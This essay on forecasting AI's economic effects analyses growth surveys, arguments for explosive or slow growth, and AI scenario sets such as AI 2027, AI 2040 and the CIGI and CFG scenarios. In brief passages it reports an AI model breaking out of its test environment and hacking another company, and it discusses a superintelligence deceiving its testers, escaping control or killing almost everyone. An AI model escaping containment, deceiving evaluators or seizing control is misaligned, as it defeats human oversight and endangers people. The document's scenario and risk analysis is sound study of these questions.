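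The example's 8-point gap is far above the threshold, which is about 3.2 points given the example's spreads and a roughly even chance that the technology arrives. Under these assumptions, the outlook splits only if growth with the technology averages more than about 5.2%.

Charts of actual forecasts can mislead in the other direction. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height. The lineup seems to have two peaks, although all the students were men. In other classes, suspiciously many men reported being exactly six feet tall. Growth forecasters also like round numbers, so a second peak in a chart of a few dozen forecasts may mean very little.

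### Testing it on growth forecasts for the late 2040s

The survey by Karger and colleagues allows a test on real forecasts because respondents forecast growth both overall and for each AI scenario. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents spent eight hours on it on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (policy researchers and AI company staff), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

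Besides the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by the end of 2030, there were two milder ones. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all the jobs that take five days. Here are the median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered | Share of variance between scenarios |
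|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

The last column compares the rapid scenario with the other two combined, and corresponds to the 86% in the made-up example. For economists it is 5.3%. Their outlook hardly splits, though it widens when they consider rapid progress, with the 80% interval moving from 0.4–5.0% overall to 1.0–7.0%.

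The economists' pooled forecasts also fail the two-peak condition. Their standard deviation is 2.7 points under rapid progress and 2.0 points under slow or moderate progress. A mix of two bell curves with those spreads can have two peaks only if their averages are at least 4.5 points apart, whatever their weights. The published variances imply a gap of only about 1.5 points.

Even if rapid progress were as likely as not, differences between scenarios would account for only about 9% of the variance, so the low probability the economists gave it (14% on average) isn't the main reason the share is small. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters whose answers are very different from those of the real economists. The invented pair expect growth of 6% or 8% with rapid progress and about 2% otherwise, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of their variance.

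Employment forecasts split no more sharply between scenarios than growth forecasts do. Differences between scenarios account for 3.7% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of the share of adults in the labor force in 2050. Across every group, date and outcome that the researchers decomposed, the highest proportion of variance explained this way was 7.0%. But the labor force forecasts have a long lower tail. Participation is 62% today, and the economists' pooled forecasts give about a 14% chance that it falls below 45% with rapid progress. A planner might reasonably worry more about that tail than about whether it forms a separate peak.

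### What the survey could have missed

Several choices in the analysis make a split harder to see. For example, the researchers capped growth at 10% a year when pooling the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. As a result, a forecast of 30% growth counts as 10%.

The researchers also excluded the same person's forecasts from the decomposition when they contradicted each other. For example, someone might give a 30% chance to a world with 10% growth but a narrow overall range around 2.5%. No distribution for the remaining 70% could make those answers consistent. This excluded about 16% of the economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s. Some of the people dropped probably saw the largest difference between scenarios.

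The analysis could not show a split within the rapid scenario, because the researchers fitted one bell curve to each respondent's median and 10th and 90th percentiles. If someone thought superhuman AI would lead to growth of either 2% or 15%, their curve would have a single broad peak somewhere in between.

The scenarios also describe AI progress only up to 2030. If progress were slow until then, superhuman AI could still arrive in 2035 and affect the economy for fifteen years by 2050. The forecasts therefore compare early arrival with every other outcome, including later arrival. This would matter more if respondents expected explosive growth after early arrival. But the median economist still forecasts only 3.5% growth for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, when the technology has existed for fifteen years or more.

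The sample may also be unrepresentative, since the researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. They suggest that the historical charts in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates. None of these problems seems large enough to turn the typical economist's 1.5-point gap into a split. The AI experts are harder to classify, because a quarter of them had a median forecast of 10% growth or more if progress is rapid. Some of them probably do have a split outlook, even though the group's pooled forecast isn't split.

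In February 2026, a separate expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample. The new panel's economists made fairly similar growth forecasts for each scenario. Under rapid progress, for example, they forecast 4.0% growth in the late 2040s, rather than 3.5%. Karger and colleagues caution that the two samples differ, so the higher probability may not mean that economists changed their minds.

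### The case for explosive growth

Outside the survey, people who work on AI often forecast much higher growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of these forecasts. Amodei has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for the economy doubling in the 2030s, perhaps every year.

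*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns published forecasts into growth paths for the world economy. Extending each path through 2045 shows how much is at stake in the disagreement:

| Growth path | Growth in 2045 | Size of the world economy after 2045 (start of 2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19% every year | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 2.74% until 2035, then 2.07% | 2.1% | 1.6 |
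| Rising steadily from 2.07% to 18% | 18% | 6.6 |
| 2.07% in 2026, 15% in 2027, then 30% | 30% | About 130 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for expecting a sudden change. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. As long as AI does only a small part of the world's research, its growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the total starts growing at close to AI's rate.

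A calculation with made-up numbers shows how abrupt this could be. Suppose human research effort grows by 4% a year, and AI research effort starts at 1% of the human level and multiplies by five every year. Total research effort then grows by 8% in the first year, 22% in the second, 78% in the third and 212% in the fourth, even though AI's growth rate never changes. An observer in the first year could easily think nothing unusual was happening.

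*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that an intelligence explosion could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by very fast industrial expansion. If so, the worlds before and after the change would differ enough to split a twenty-year outlook into separate futures.

More research leads to economic growth only if it produces useful technology and people then build and use it. Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but think double-digit growth in the next 10–15 years is extremely unlikely. They expect long delays before the economic effects appear and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They point out that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

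Growth of 4–5% would be a huge change from 2%, but it wouldn't produce two peaks in the made-up example, where the threshold is about 5.2%. The outlook would have one peak with a thick upper tail. (Moll and Imas don't forecast as far ahead as 2046, and they leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.)

### How much work AI can replace

Parts of the economy that AI can't speed up could hold back overall growth. Suppose AI makes output grow by 30% a year in industries with a fifth of all spending, while everything else grows by 2%. The whole economy then grows by 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6%. But if the products of the fast industries become so cheap that they fall to a tenth of spending, growth drops to 4.8%. Economists call this growing influence of the slower industries on overall growth the Baumol effect.

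The effect weakens if AI and robots can do nearly everything, because few slow industries then remain. Karger and colleagues sort economists' views largely by how broadly those economists think AI can replace human labor. In the most optimistic models, AI produces both goods and new ideas, and the extra output pays for more AI. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed these arguments and gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labor is developed.

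That estimate implies a split even after the technology arrives. Explosive growth requires both AI that can replace most labor and an economy that responds explosively to it. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%. The chance by 2046 should be lower, because the estimate covers the period to the end of the century.

Economists who expect small effects mostly assume that AI will affect far fewer tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares forecasts by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which use the same formula with different inputs. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times as much. Even the higher estimate is far too small to produce a second peak. Both estimates are mainly for AI that does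 a limited set of tasks, so they are weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all of them.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the explosive forecasts for a different reason. They accept that AI could eventually transform the economy but expect it to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between what AI can do and its effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and deployment depends on organizations, regulations and habits that change slowly. They think this would hold even if AI systems began improving themselves.

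A growth forecast can be low for different reasons. Acemoglu expects AI to have a small effect, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with a large effect that has barely begun by 2046. A planner with a twenty-year horizon might treat these views alike, but one planning for 2080 should distinguish between them.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* tries to identify the assumptions behind slow diffusion, and examines whether companies could develop AGI in an "ivory tower". If AI has to learn many jobs through real use, slow deployment also slows how quickly it becomes more capable. If companies can develop AGI almost entirely on their own computers, it might arrive before most of the economy has adapted, and could then help organizations adopt it. A forecast of a long delay is harder to defend in that case, although an AI system still couldn't build a power station overnight or force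 a regulator to approve a drug.

### Why the two sides still disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected growth forecasts from "AI insiders" and from economists and institutions. He thinks the two groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. That conflicts with Karger and colleagues, who found that their respondents disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects. For the late 2040s, economists' disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for 19.4% of the total variance, while disagreement linked to the scenarios' probabilities accounts for 0.3%.

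These findings may be less contradictory than they look. Cunningham compares public forecasts from people with very different expectations of AI, while Karger and colleagues compare economists with one another. Respondents may also have pictured somewhat different capabilities under the "rapid" label. One might imagine AI that only just meets the description in 2030, while another imagines AI far beyond it and still improving. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it had little effect, because respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

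Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagreed widely even with incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they have different starting beliefs. A forecaster who starts from two centuries of fairly steady growth needs a lot of evidence before predicting 15% growth, while one who starts from the idea that machines will do all the work might think that a forecast of steady growth needs justifying.

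A planner who can't tell who is right can combine the competing forecasts in a mixture. Suppose the planner gives an 80% chance to ordinary growth, averaging 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 20% chance to explosive growth, averaging 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 80% interval for growth then runs from 0.2% to 15%, and the distribution has two peaks, the second about a tenth as high as the first. A minority weight on explosive growth is enough to split the planner's outlook, even if hardly any individual economist has a split outlook.

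There is only thin evidence that 20% isn't an absurd weight. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15% in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which corresponds to a 20% chance. But one side of the bet thinks the chance is above 20% and the other thinks it is below, and neither side is necessarily representative of anyone else.

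### Whether gradual arrival fills the gap

The original example assumed that growth jumps from 2% to 10% as soon as the technology arrives. Suppose instead that it climbs steadily over several years. With the same hazard rate of 3.5% a year, these are the chances of being at each stage after twenty years:

| Time from arrival to full effect | Not arrived | Growth still climbing | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
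| Immediate | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| 5 years | 49% | 10% | 41% |
| 10 years | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| 20 years | 49% | 51% | 0% |

If growth takes five years to climb, the two peaks stay almost intact. If it takes ten, the dip between them becomes shallower. If it takes twenty, the second peak nearly disappears, leaving one peak around 2% and a long, almost flat stretch of probability towards 10%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects take decades, the twenty-year outlook for growth is wide but doesn't really split, even though the technology has the same chance of arriving and the same eventual effect as in the faster cases.

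*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes a gradual path like this, with growth rising steadily from 2% to 18%. Growth is about 10% in 2035, so it passes through the values that the sudden version skips. A forecaster who is unsure how long the rise would take should mix the rows of the table, which makes the gap shallower but may not fill it.

Uncertainty about the arrival date affects growth rates much less. If the climb takes only a year or two, growth in 2046 will be about 10% whether the technology arrived in 2030 or 2040. The size of the economy is different, because it depends on every year since arrival. With growth of 2% before arrival and 10% afterwards, these are the results after twenty years:

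| Technology arrives | Size of the economy after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 6.7 |
| After 5 years | 4.6 |
| After 10 years | 3.2 |
| After 15 years | 2.2 |
| Not within 20 years | 1.5 |

Arrival can happen in any year, so the possible sizes of the economy fill the whole range from 1.5 to 6.7. Under the same assumptions, the outlook for growth in 2046 has two clear peaks, while the outlook for the size of the economy has one peak near 1.5 and a long upper tail. A government would face two distinct outcomes when forecasting how fast its tax revenue will grow in the late 2040s, but mostly not when forecasting the level of that revenue.

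Futures with similar growth can also differ in something more important. One of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed worried that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, destroying most of civilization and reducing growth to zero. Growth could also be close to zero in a world where AI disappoints and the population ages. A forecast of growth alone would make those two worlds look similar, though hardly any planner would want to treat them the same way. The gradual arrival of AI may change the probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether people keep control of AI at all, but it can't create intermediate outcomes.

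## Scenario classes and how they are built

A planner who cares whether people will still control AI in 2046 has to group possible futures by that question, and decide how many groups to keep and where to divide them. Several organisations have grouped AI futures in this way since 2025. Their results all contain stories about the next five to fifteen years, but some are predictions, some are illustrations and one is a proposal.

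### Scenarios, classes, forecasts and plans

An economist at a finance ministry worried about AI and jobs might write this scenario: in 2031 a company releases an AI system that can do a bookkeeper's whole job, accounting firms halve their staff, insurers follow, and by 2035 unemployment is six percentage points higher than it would have been. The ministry might then define a wider scenario class as every future in which AI raises unemployment by at least five points before 2046. This class includes the bookkeeping story and also one in which robots replace drivers in the 2040s.

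For example, a forecaster might estimate a 25% chance that the future falls in the high-unemployment class, and a government might plan to extend unemployment benefits from six months to two years if high unemployment starts to develop.

The scenario will almost certainly be wrong in its details, but it can still help the ministry notice that its benefits system couldn't cope. The forecast can be badly calibrated. The plan can be good even if the ministry never needs it. The scenario class can be more or less useful, but not true or false.

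### What makes a set of classes useful

Scenario classes shouldn't overlap, or a ministry with a plan for each class won't know which plan applies. "High unemployment" and "rapid AI progress" are a bad pair because both could happen at once. The classes should also cover every future that matters for the decision. A ministry can meet both requirements by dividing futures according to how much AI adds to the unemployment rate: less than two percentage points, two to five, or more than five.

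Each class should also call for a different decision. If the ministry would do the same thing after a rise of six points as after a rise of ten, separating the two cases only adds work.

Finally, the ministry must be able to tell which class is coming true while it can still act. Unemployment figures come out every month, but they don't show how much of a rise is due to AI, and a recession might produce the same rise for a year or more. If the ministry would pay the same benefits whatever the cause, it would do better to define the class by total unemployment.

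These requirements pull against each other. Finer classes fit the decisions more closely, but they are harder to tell apart in time.

### Kahn and Wack

Herman Kahn made scenarios a policy tool at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s by working out step by step how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table of possible postwar states, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Many people at the time thought nuclear war had only one possible outcome, the end of civilisation. Kahn's recovery times were little more than guesses, but a government that distinguishes 20 million deaths from 80 million has a reason to build shelters, which it would lack if it saw only one possible outcome.

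Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that the company's first scenarios, in the early 1970s, combined obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. His team then looked for what was already settled. Demand for oil was growing quickly, and some exporting countries were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output. The team's next, more successful scenarios included one family with a disruption in oil supply and another in which the smooth growth managers expected continued, but only because several unlikely things all went right.

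Shell's managers had already thought about a jump in the oil price before it roughly quadrupled after October 1973. The evidence that this forethought helped comes mainly from people who worked at Shell. Still, the disruption class was useful even though it didn't specify a date or a cause, because a sudden price rise would call for much the same response whatever caused it.

### Crossing two unknowns

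The simplest way to build classes is to pick the two unknowns that matter most to the decision, choose two values for each, and cross them to get four cases. The planner then writes a story for each case and looks for early signs of it. The finance ministry might cross the number of jobs that AI replaces with the place where AI companies pay tax:

| | AI profits mostly taxed at home | AI profits mostly taxed abroad |
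|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few workers | Keep present policy | Revise the rules on taxing foreign companies |
| AI replaces many workers | Pay for longer benefits out of higher revenue | Find new revenue before benefits have to rise |

The four cases built from the two unknowns don't overlap, and each leads to a different decision. However, they leave out everything else. If the two unknowns are closely linked, one of the cases may also be nearly impossible.

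In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) plot five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the best systems is. They built the scenarios another way and use these two axes only to display them. They warn that the positions are approximate. The chart is easy to read, but its axes don't show whether the United States and China sign a treaty or start an arms race, and two of the scenarios are named after those outcomes.

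### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The five scenarios come from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think-tank, which published them in July 2025. It used morphological analysis, a method for handling more than two unknowns:

1. List the key unknowns.
2. List the possible values of each.
3. Form every combination and discard those that are inconsistent.
4. Group the rest.

The Centre's staff began with 25 unknowns that could change major decisions about AI. They cut these to nine by removing causes that work mainly through another item on the list, such as an economic crisis, and effects that largely follow from one, such as job loss. Each of the nine has a yes-or-no threshold:

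| Unknown | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold |
| Guardrails | Safeguards prevent any misuse that kills over a million people, does over $100 billion of damage or shifts an election by over 3% |
| Scalable alignment | A known method reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work |
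| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with over 10²⁷ calculations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most powerful or dangerous AI |

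Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations describes four reasons for discarding some of them:

- If AI research isn't automated, alignment is less pressing, so the scenarios don't need to vary it.
- Governments wouldn't start an arms race without automated AI research.
- One developer can't be a year ahead of everybody while the US lead over China is under a year, unless an international agreement coordinates development.
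- Where powerful open-weight models exist, the scenarios assume large-scale misuse.

These rules leave 5 of the 8 combinations of research, alignment and rivalry, 7 of the 8 combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement, and 3 of the 4 combinations of open weights and guardrails. Both outcomes for useful agents are still possible, so 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations remain. The staff then grouped these into ten storylines, mostly by judgment. They asked whether changing an unknown would change what a policymaker should do, and if it wouldn't, they merged the variation into another storyline.

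Feedback from 20 outside experts helped shape five scenarios with alternative endings. In the Plateau, a shortage of good data stalls progress, leading to either a calm period of cheap, useful AI or a wave of cyberattacks. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate with agents that still need human supervision. In Diplomacy, a major incident slows development, and countries either keep AI under control or drift back into competition. In Arms Race, state-backed projects lead to war or a long standoff. In Take-off, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

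### Which future is coming true?

The stories are hard to tell apart early on because several share the same opening, and Arms Race matches Diplomacy on research automation until 2027. The Diplomacy ending in which the pause breaks down can also come to resemble Arms Race or Take-off, so the classes overlap.

The Centre's assumptions about computing power don't help much in telling its scenarios apart. The largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, but by 3.25 in both Diplomacy and Arms Race. Outsiders would struggle to measure even the difference between Plateau and Take-off, because companies rarely reveal how much computing power they use.

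The nine unknowns are easier to track. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the top American companies are no more than about two months apart. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate that Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones, though they suspected the true gap was larger. On those figures, the US has a narrow lead and no American company is clearly ahead of the others. If both conditions held, 60 of the 210 combinations would remain.

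It is less clear whether automated research has reached its threshold of three times the historical rate of AI progress. METR estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice the historical rate, but the top of its plausible range reaches the threshold.

A more basic problem for the finance ministry is that the set leaves out job loss. The Centre removed it because job loss depends largely on how autonomously AI can work. That is reasonable for a regulator of AI developers, but the ministry would have to put it back.

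### Canada's national security scenarios

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think-tank, built a smaller set for a workshop with the Canadian government in March 2025. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain, the set starts from three unknowns: five possible speeds of AI progress up to 2030, whether people can control the systems, and whether there are many leading developers, a few or one. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios:

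| Scenario for 2030 | Main response |
|---|---|
| AI barely improves and is controllable | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced, but still below human level in some key abilities | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Rival powers have controllable superintelligence | Cooperate to reduce the risk of war |
| One power has controllable superintelligence | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
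| Superintelligence is out of control | Cooperate beforehand to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly interchangeable. During a plateau, nobody could rule out an imminent breakthrough, so a government would have to prepare for both. This is a good use of the requirement that planners be able to tell classes apart.

The same requirement causes trouble in the last three rows. A superintelligent system might deceive the people who test it, so a government could think it was in one of the controllable cases until it was too late. Although the classes call for different decisions, prevention has to start before anyone knows which one applies.

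### AI 2027 and AI 2040

*AI 2027* tells one story with two endings instead of using a grid of combinations. The story splits at a vote on whether the leading company should slow down. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, a short slowdown gives the company just enough time to align its systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario period by period, then threw it away and started again, using about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They call it their best guess and state that "our goal is predictive accuracy", but also say that it depicts only one of many possible futures.

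The general course of *AI 2027* is a prediction, and most of the details are illustrations. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the authors tried to choose the most likely answer on the big points but had to invent much of the rest. For example, they picked specific goals for the AI systems, although Lifland recalled giving those goals only about a 10–20% chance.

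Choosing the most likely event every month wouldn't have worked either. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. Over 30 months, at least one such event is more likely than not, but a story built from each month's most likely event would contain none. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still has too few strange events.

The authors also tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer than a few months, but every version needed geopolitical assumptions they found unrealistic.

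*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same group, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026, describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices in the story while everybody else behaves naturally. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

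Plan A is one of five options that a US president might face in 2028 or 2029:

- Plan D: race ahead as fast as possible.
- Plan C: slow down a little, but stay ahead of China.
- Plan B: slow down a little and also try to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage.
- Plan A: make a verified deal with China and develop AI more slowly.
- Plan S: shut it all down.

These classes sort futures by what one government decides, whereas the CIGI set sorts them by what might happen to a government. This difference depends on the reader. An American president can choose among the five options, but for the Canadian government they are mostly outside events, and it would need its own plan for each.

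| Set | What separates the futures | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no unknowns | Illustration |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Speed of progress, control, number of leading developers | Illustration, deliberately weighted towards extreme cases |
| *AI 2027* | Whether the leading company slows down | Prediction of the general course, with illustrative details |
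| *AI 2040*, Plan A | What the US government decides | Proposal |
| *AI 2040*, Plans B, C, D and S | What the US government decides | Illustrations of the alternatives |

Even a scenario openly written as a proposal contains predictions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in Plan A apart from the main recommendations is a guess about what would follow from them. For example, the United States pays foreigners a smaller share of AI's profits than it pays its own citizens. The authors would prefer to pay foreigners more, but they thought a smaller payment was realistic. Kokotajlo accepts that they could have distinguished more clearly between what they recommend and what they predict.

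### A year in the title

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction about 2027. An early newspaper column, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), was fairly careful and compared it to thoroughly researched science fiction built from the authors' best guesses. Later coverage was less careful, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that implied the authors had been confident about the year.

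When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the group began the first draft in early 2024. By the time it moved, changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, as Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast, so the group kept 2027.

Some journalists then compared the most likely year in the 2025 forecast with a median from the new forecasts. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over those nine months, but measuring from the year in the title made the delay look about a year longer.

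The authors are partly to blame for the confusion, because they put a year in the title and said they were aiming for accuracy. Lifland agrees that the name contributed. The year may also be less wrong than the coverage suggested, since by November 2026 the group again expected a major milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

AI Futures Project has graded its story twice. In February 2026, it found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The project had expected the best score on a standard programming test to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

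By August, Lifland and colleagues put the speed at 70–90%. They had dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so this doesn't necessarily mean that reality was catching up with the story. They also judged the mid-2026 chapter, in which China centralises its AI research, to be more of a miss. In July, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, which was worse misbehaviour than anything in the story for 2026. But the US government had been more willing to restrain AI companies than the authors expected.

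That is a good record for such a detailed story, even allowing for the authors grading themselves, but it covers the easier part. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the chapters up to the end of 2026 largely on existing trends, and warned that the later ones were much less certain. In the story, AI takes a year to go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

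### Choosing the futures that suit the author

The choice of scenarios can influence what readers conclude. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. A government that used these scenarios to decide whether to ban such models would see their dangers and few of their benefits. The calm ending of the Plateau scenario is closest to the omitted case, but its open models are mostly older or smaller.

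Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. Three of their five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, and two of those assume that people can control it, which they consider highly unlikely. This selection is fine for finding gaps in a government's preparations, but it is misleading if a reader takes three out of five to mean a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030.

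*AI 2040* is more open to the objection because it argues for one of the options. In the short stories for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance with the deal. The authors chose that assumption, and a supporter of Plan C could write a version in which a limited deal succeeds.

Publishing discarded cases and the reasons for discarding them helps critics find gaps in a scenario set. They can see the gap in the Centre's set only because it listed its reasons. Outside reviewers can also improve a set. The Arms Race scenario originally led only to open conflict, and the Centre added the long standoff after experts objected. But the reviewers need to come from different circles. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cass-Beggs and da Mota were all among the Centre's 20 experts, so similarities between the sets are weak evidence that the classes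 are right.

### Futures outside every class

The real future might also fall outside every class. Nine yes-or-no questions cover every possible combination of answers, but gaps appear when scenario writers discard some combinations or leave out an unknown that turns out to matter.

The rule against an arms race without automated research is risky, for example, because governments could start racing when they only expect automation. In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, a few months after AI has sped up algorithmic progress by only 50%. If a real government did that and the automation never came, the result would be a combination that the Centre had discarded as unrealistic.

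The CIGI set has no scenario around human-level AI because Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately. But in Plan A, the world pauses for years when AI is roughly at the level of top human experts. Lifland told AXRP that even without a deal, the step from automated coding to superintelligence has about a one-in-five chance of taking more than ten years.

A planner can always add a class called "anything else", which makes the set complete but offers no specific plan. Defining classes by their effect on the planner usually works better than defining them by cause. If the finance ministry defines a class only by the unemployment rate, the class will cover causes that nobody has imagined. But the ministry won't recognise the class until people have started losing their jobs.

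## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A finance ministry that has sorted scenarios into classes by how much AI raises unemployment still has to divide its budget among them. If it prepares only for mass unemployment and ignores the milder classes, it is acting as if mass unemployment were fairly likely, very damaging, or both. Forecasters take this as a reason to give each class a probability. Many scenario writers refuse to do so, and climate researchers have argued over whether to assign probabilities for 25 years.

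### Open weights or none

The main argument for assigning probabilities is that planners will weigh scenarios anyway. The climatologist Stephen Schneider made this case after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published scenarios without probabilities in 2000. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument as a warning that decision-makers will otherwise invent their own weights without the techniques experts use to control bias. Critics can also challenge a published probability and eventually score it against what happened, which they can't do with the word "plausible".

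CCSP's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US government's climate research program, adds that scenario developers make judgments about likelihood even when they leave out the numbers. They wouldn't spend months on a scenario they considered too improbable to matter, so including one implies that they think its probability is above some threshold.

The argument against assigning probabilities starts from deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004) that experts' probabilities may then describe the world badly and lead governments to prepare for too narrow a range of futures. Officials also tend to believe whichever distribution suits their existing values, and to treat any published distribution as the true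 one.

Lempert and colleagues propose starting with the policies. Analysts test each one in many simulated futures, find the ones where it fails, and only then ask how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different choice. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes an early study of this kind, which compared carbon taxes and subsidies for low-carbon technology in 1,611 futures built from 30 inputs. The tax was worth having in every future, and the subsidy was worth having except where climate damage was small and the technology spread easily. The analysts therefore needed probabilities for only two of the 30 inputs.

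A simpler calculation shows when this works. Suppose preparing a better benefits system costs $1 billion now and would save $10 billion if unemployment rose sharply. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, if the probability of that class is above

1/10 = 10%.

Officials who put the probability at 15% and 60% should support the same policy despite their disagreement. If another official's estimate is 3%, which would support a different policy, the ministry has to decide who is more likely to be right, even if it calls the uncertainty deep. Lempert and colleagues' method therefore reduces how many probabilities a planner needs and how precise they have to be, but the planner often still needs some.

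### The IPCC's 40 scenarios

The 40 scenarios that Schneider objected to described greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and were produced with six computer models. In one of the most widely used, the world emitted about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and in another it emitted 5.2 billion. The IPCC assigned no probability to any scenario, and its writing team cautioned against building a central "best-estimate" scenario from the set.

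IPCC's *2.2 Scenarios*, published the following year, argues that probabilities "cannot be rigorously assigned" because nobody can predict the long-range global future. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied similarly to Schneider in *Nature*, arguing that a society's future isn't a repeatable experiment. They feared that expert probabilities would suggest knowledge that nobody had.

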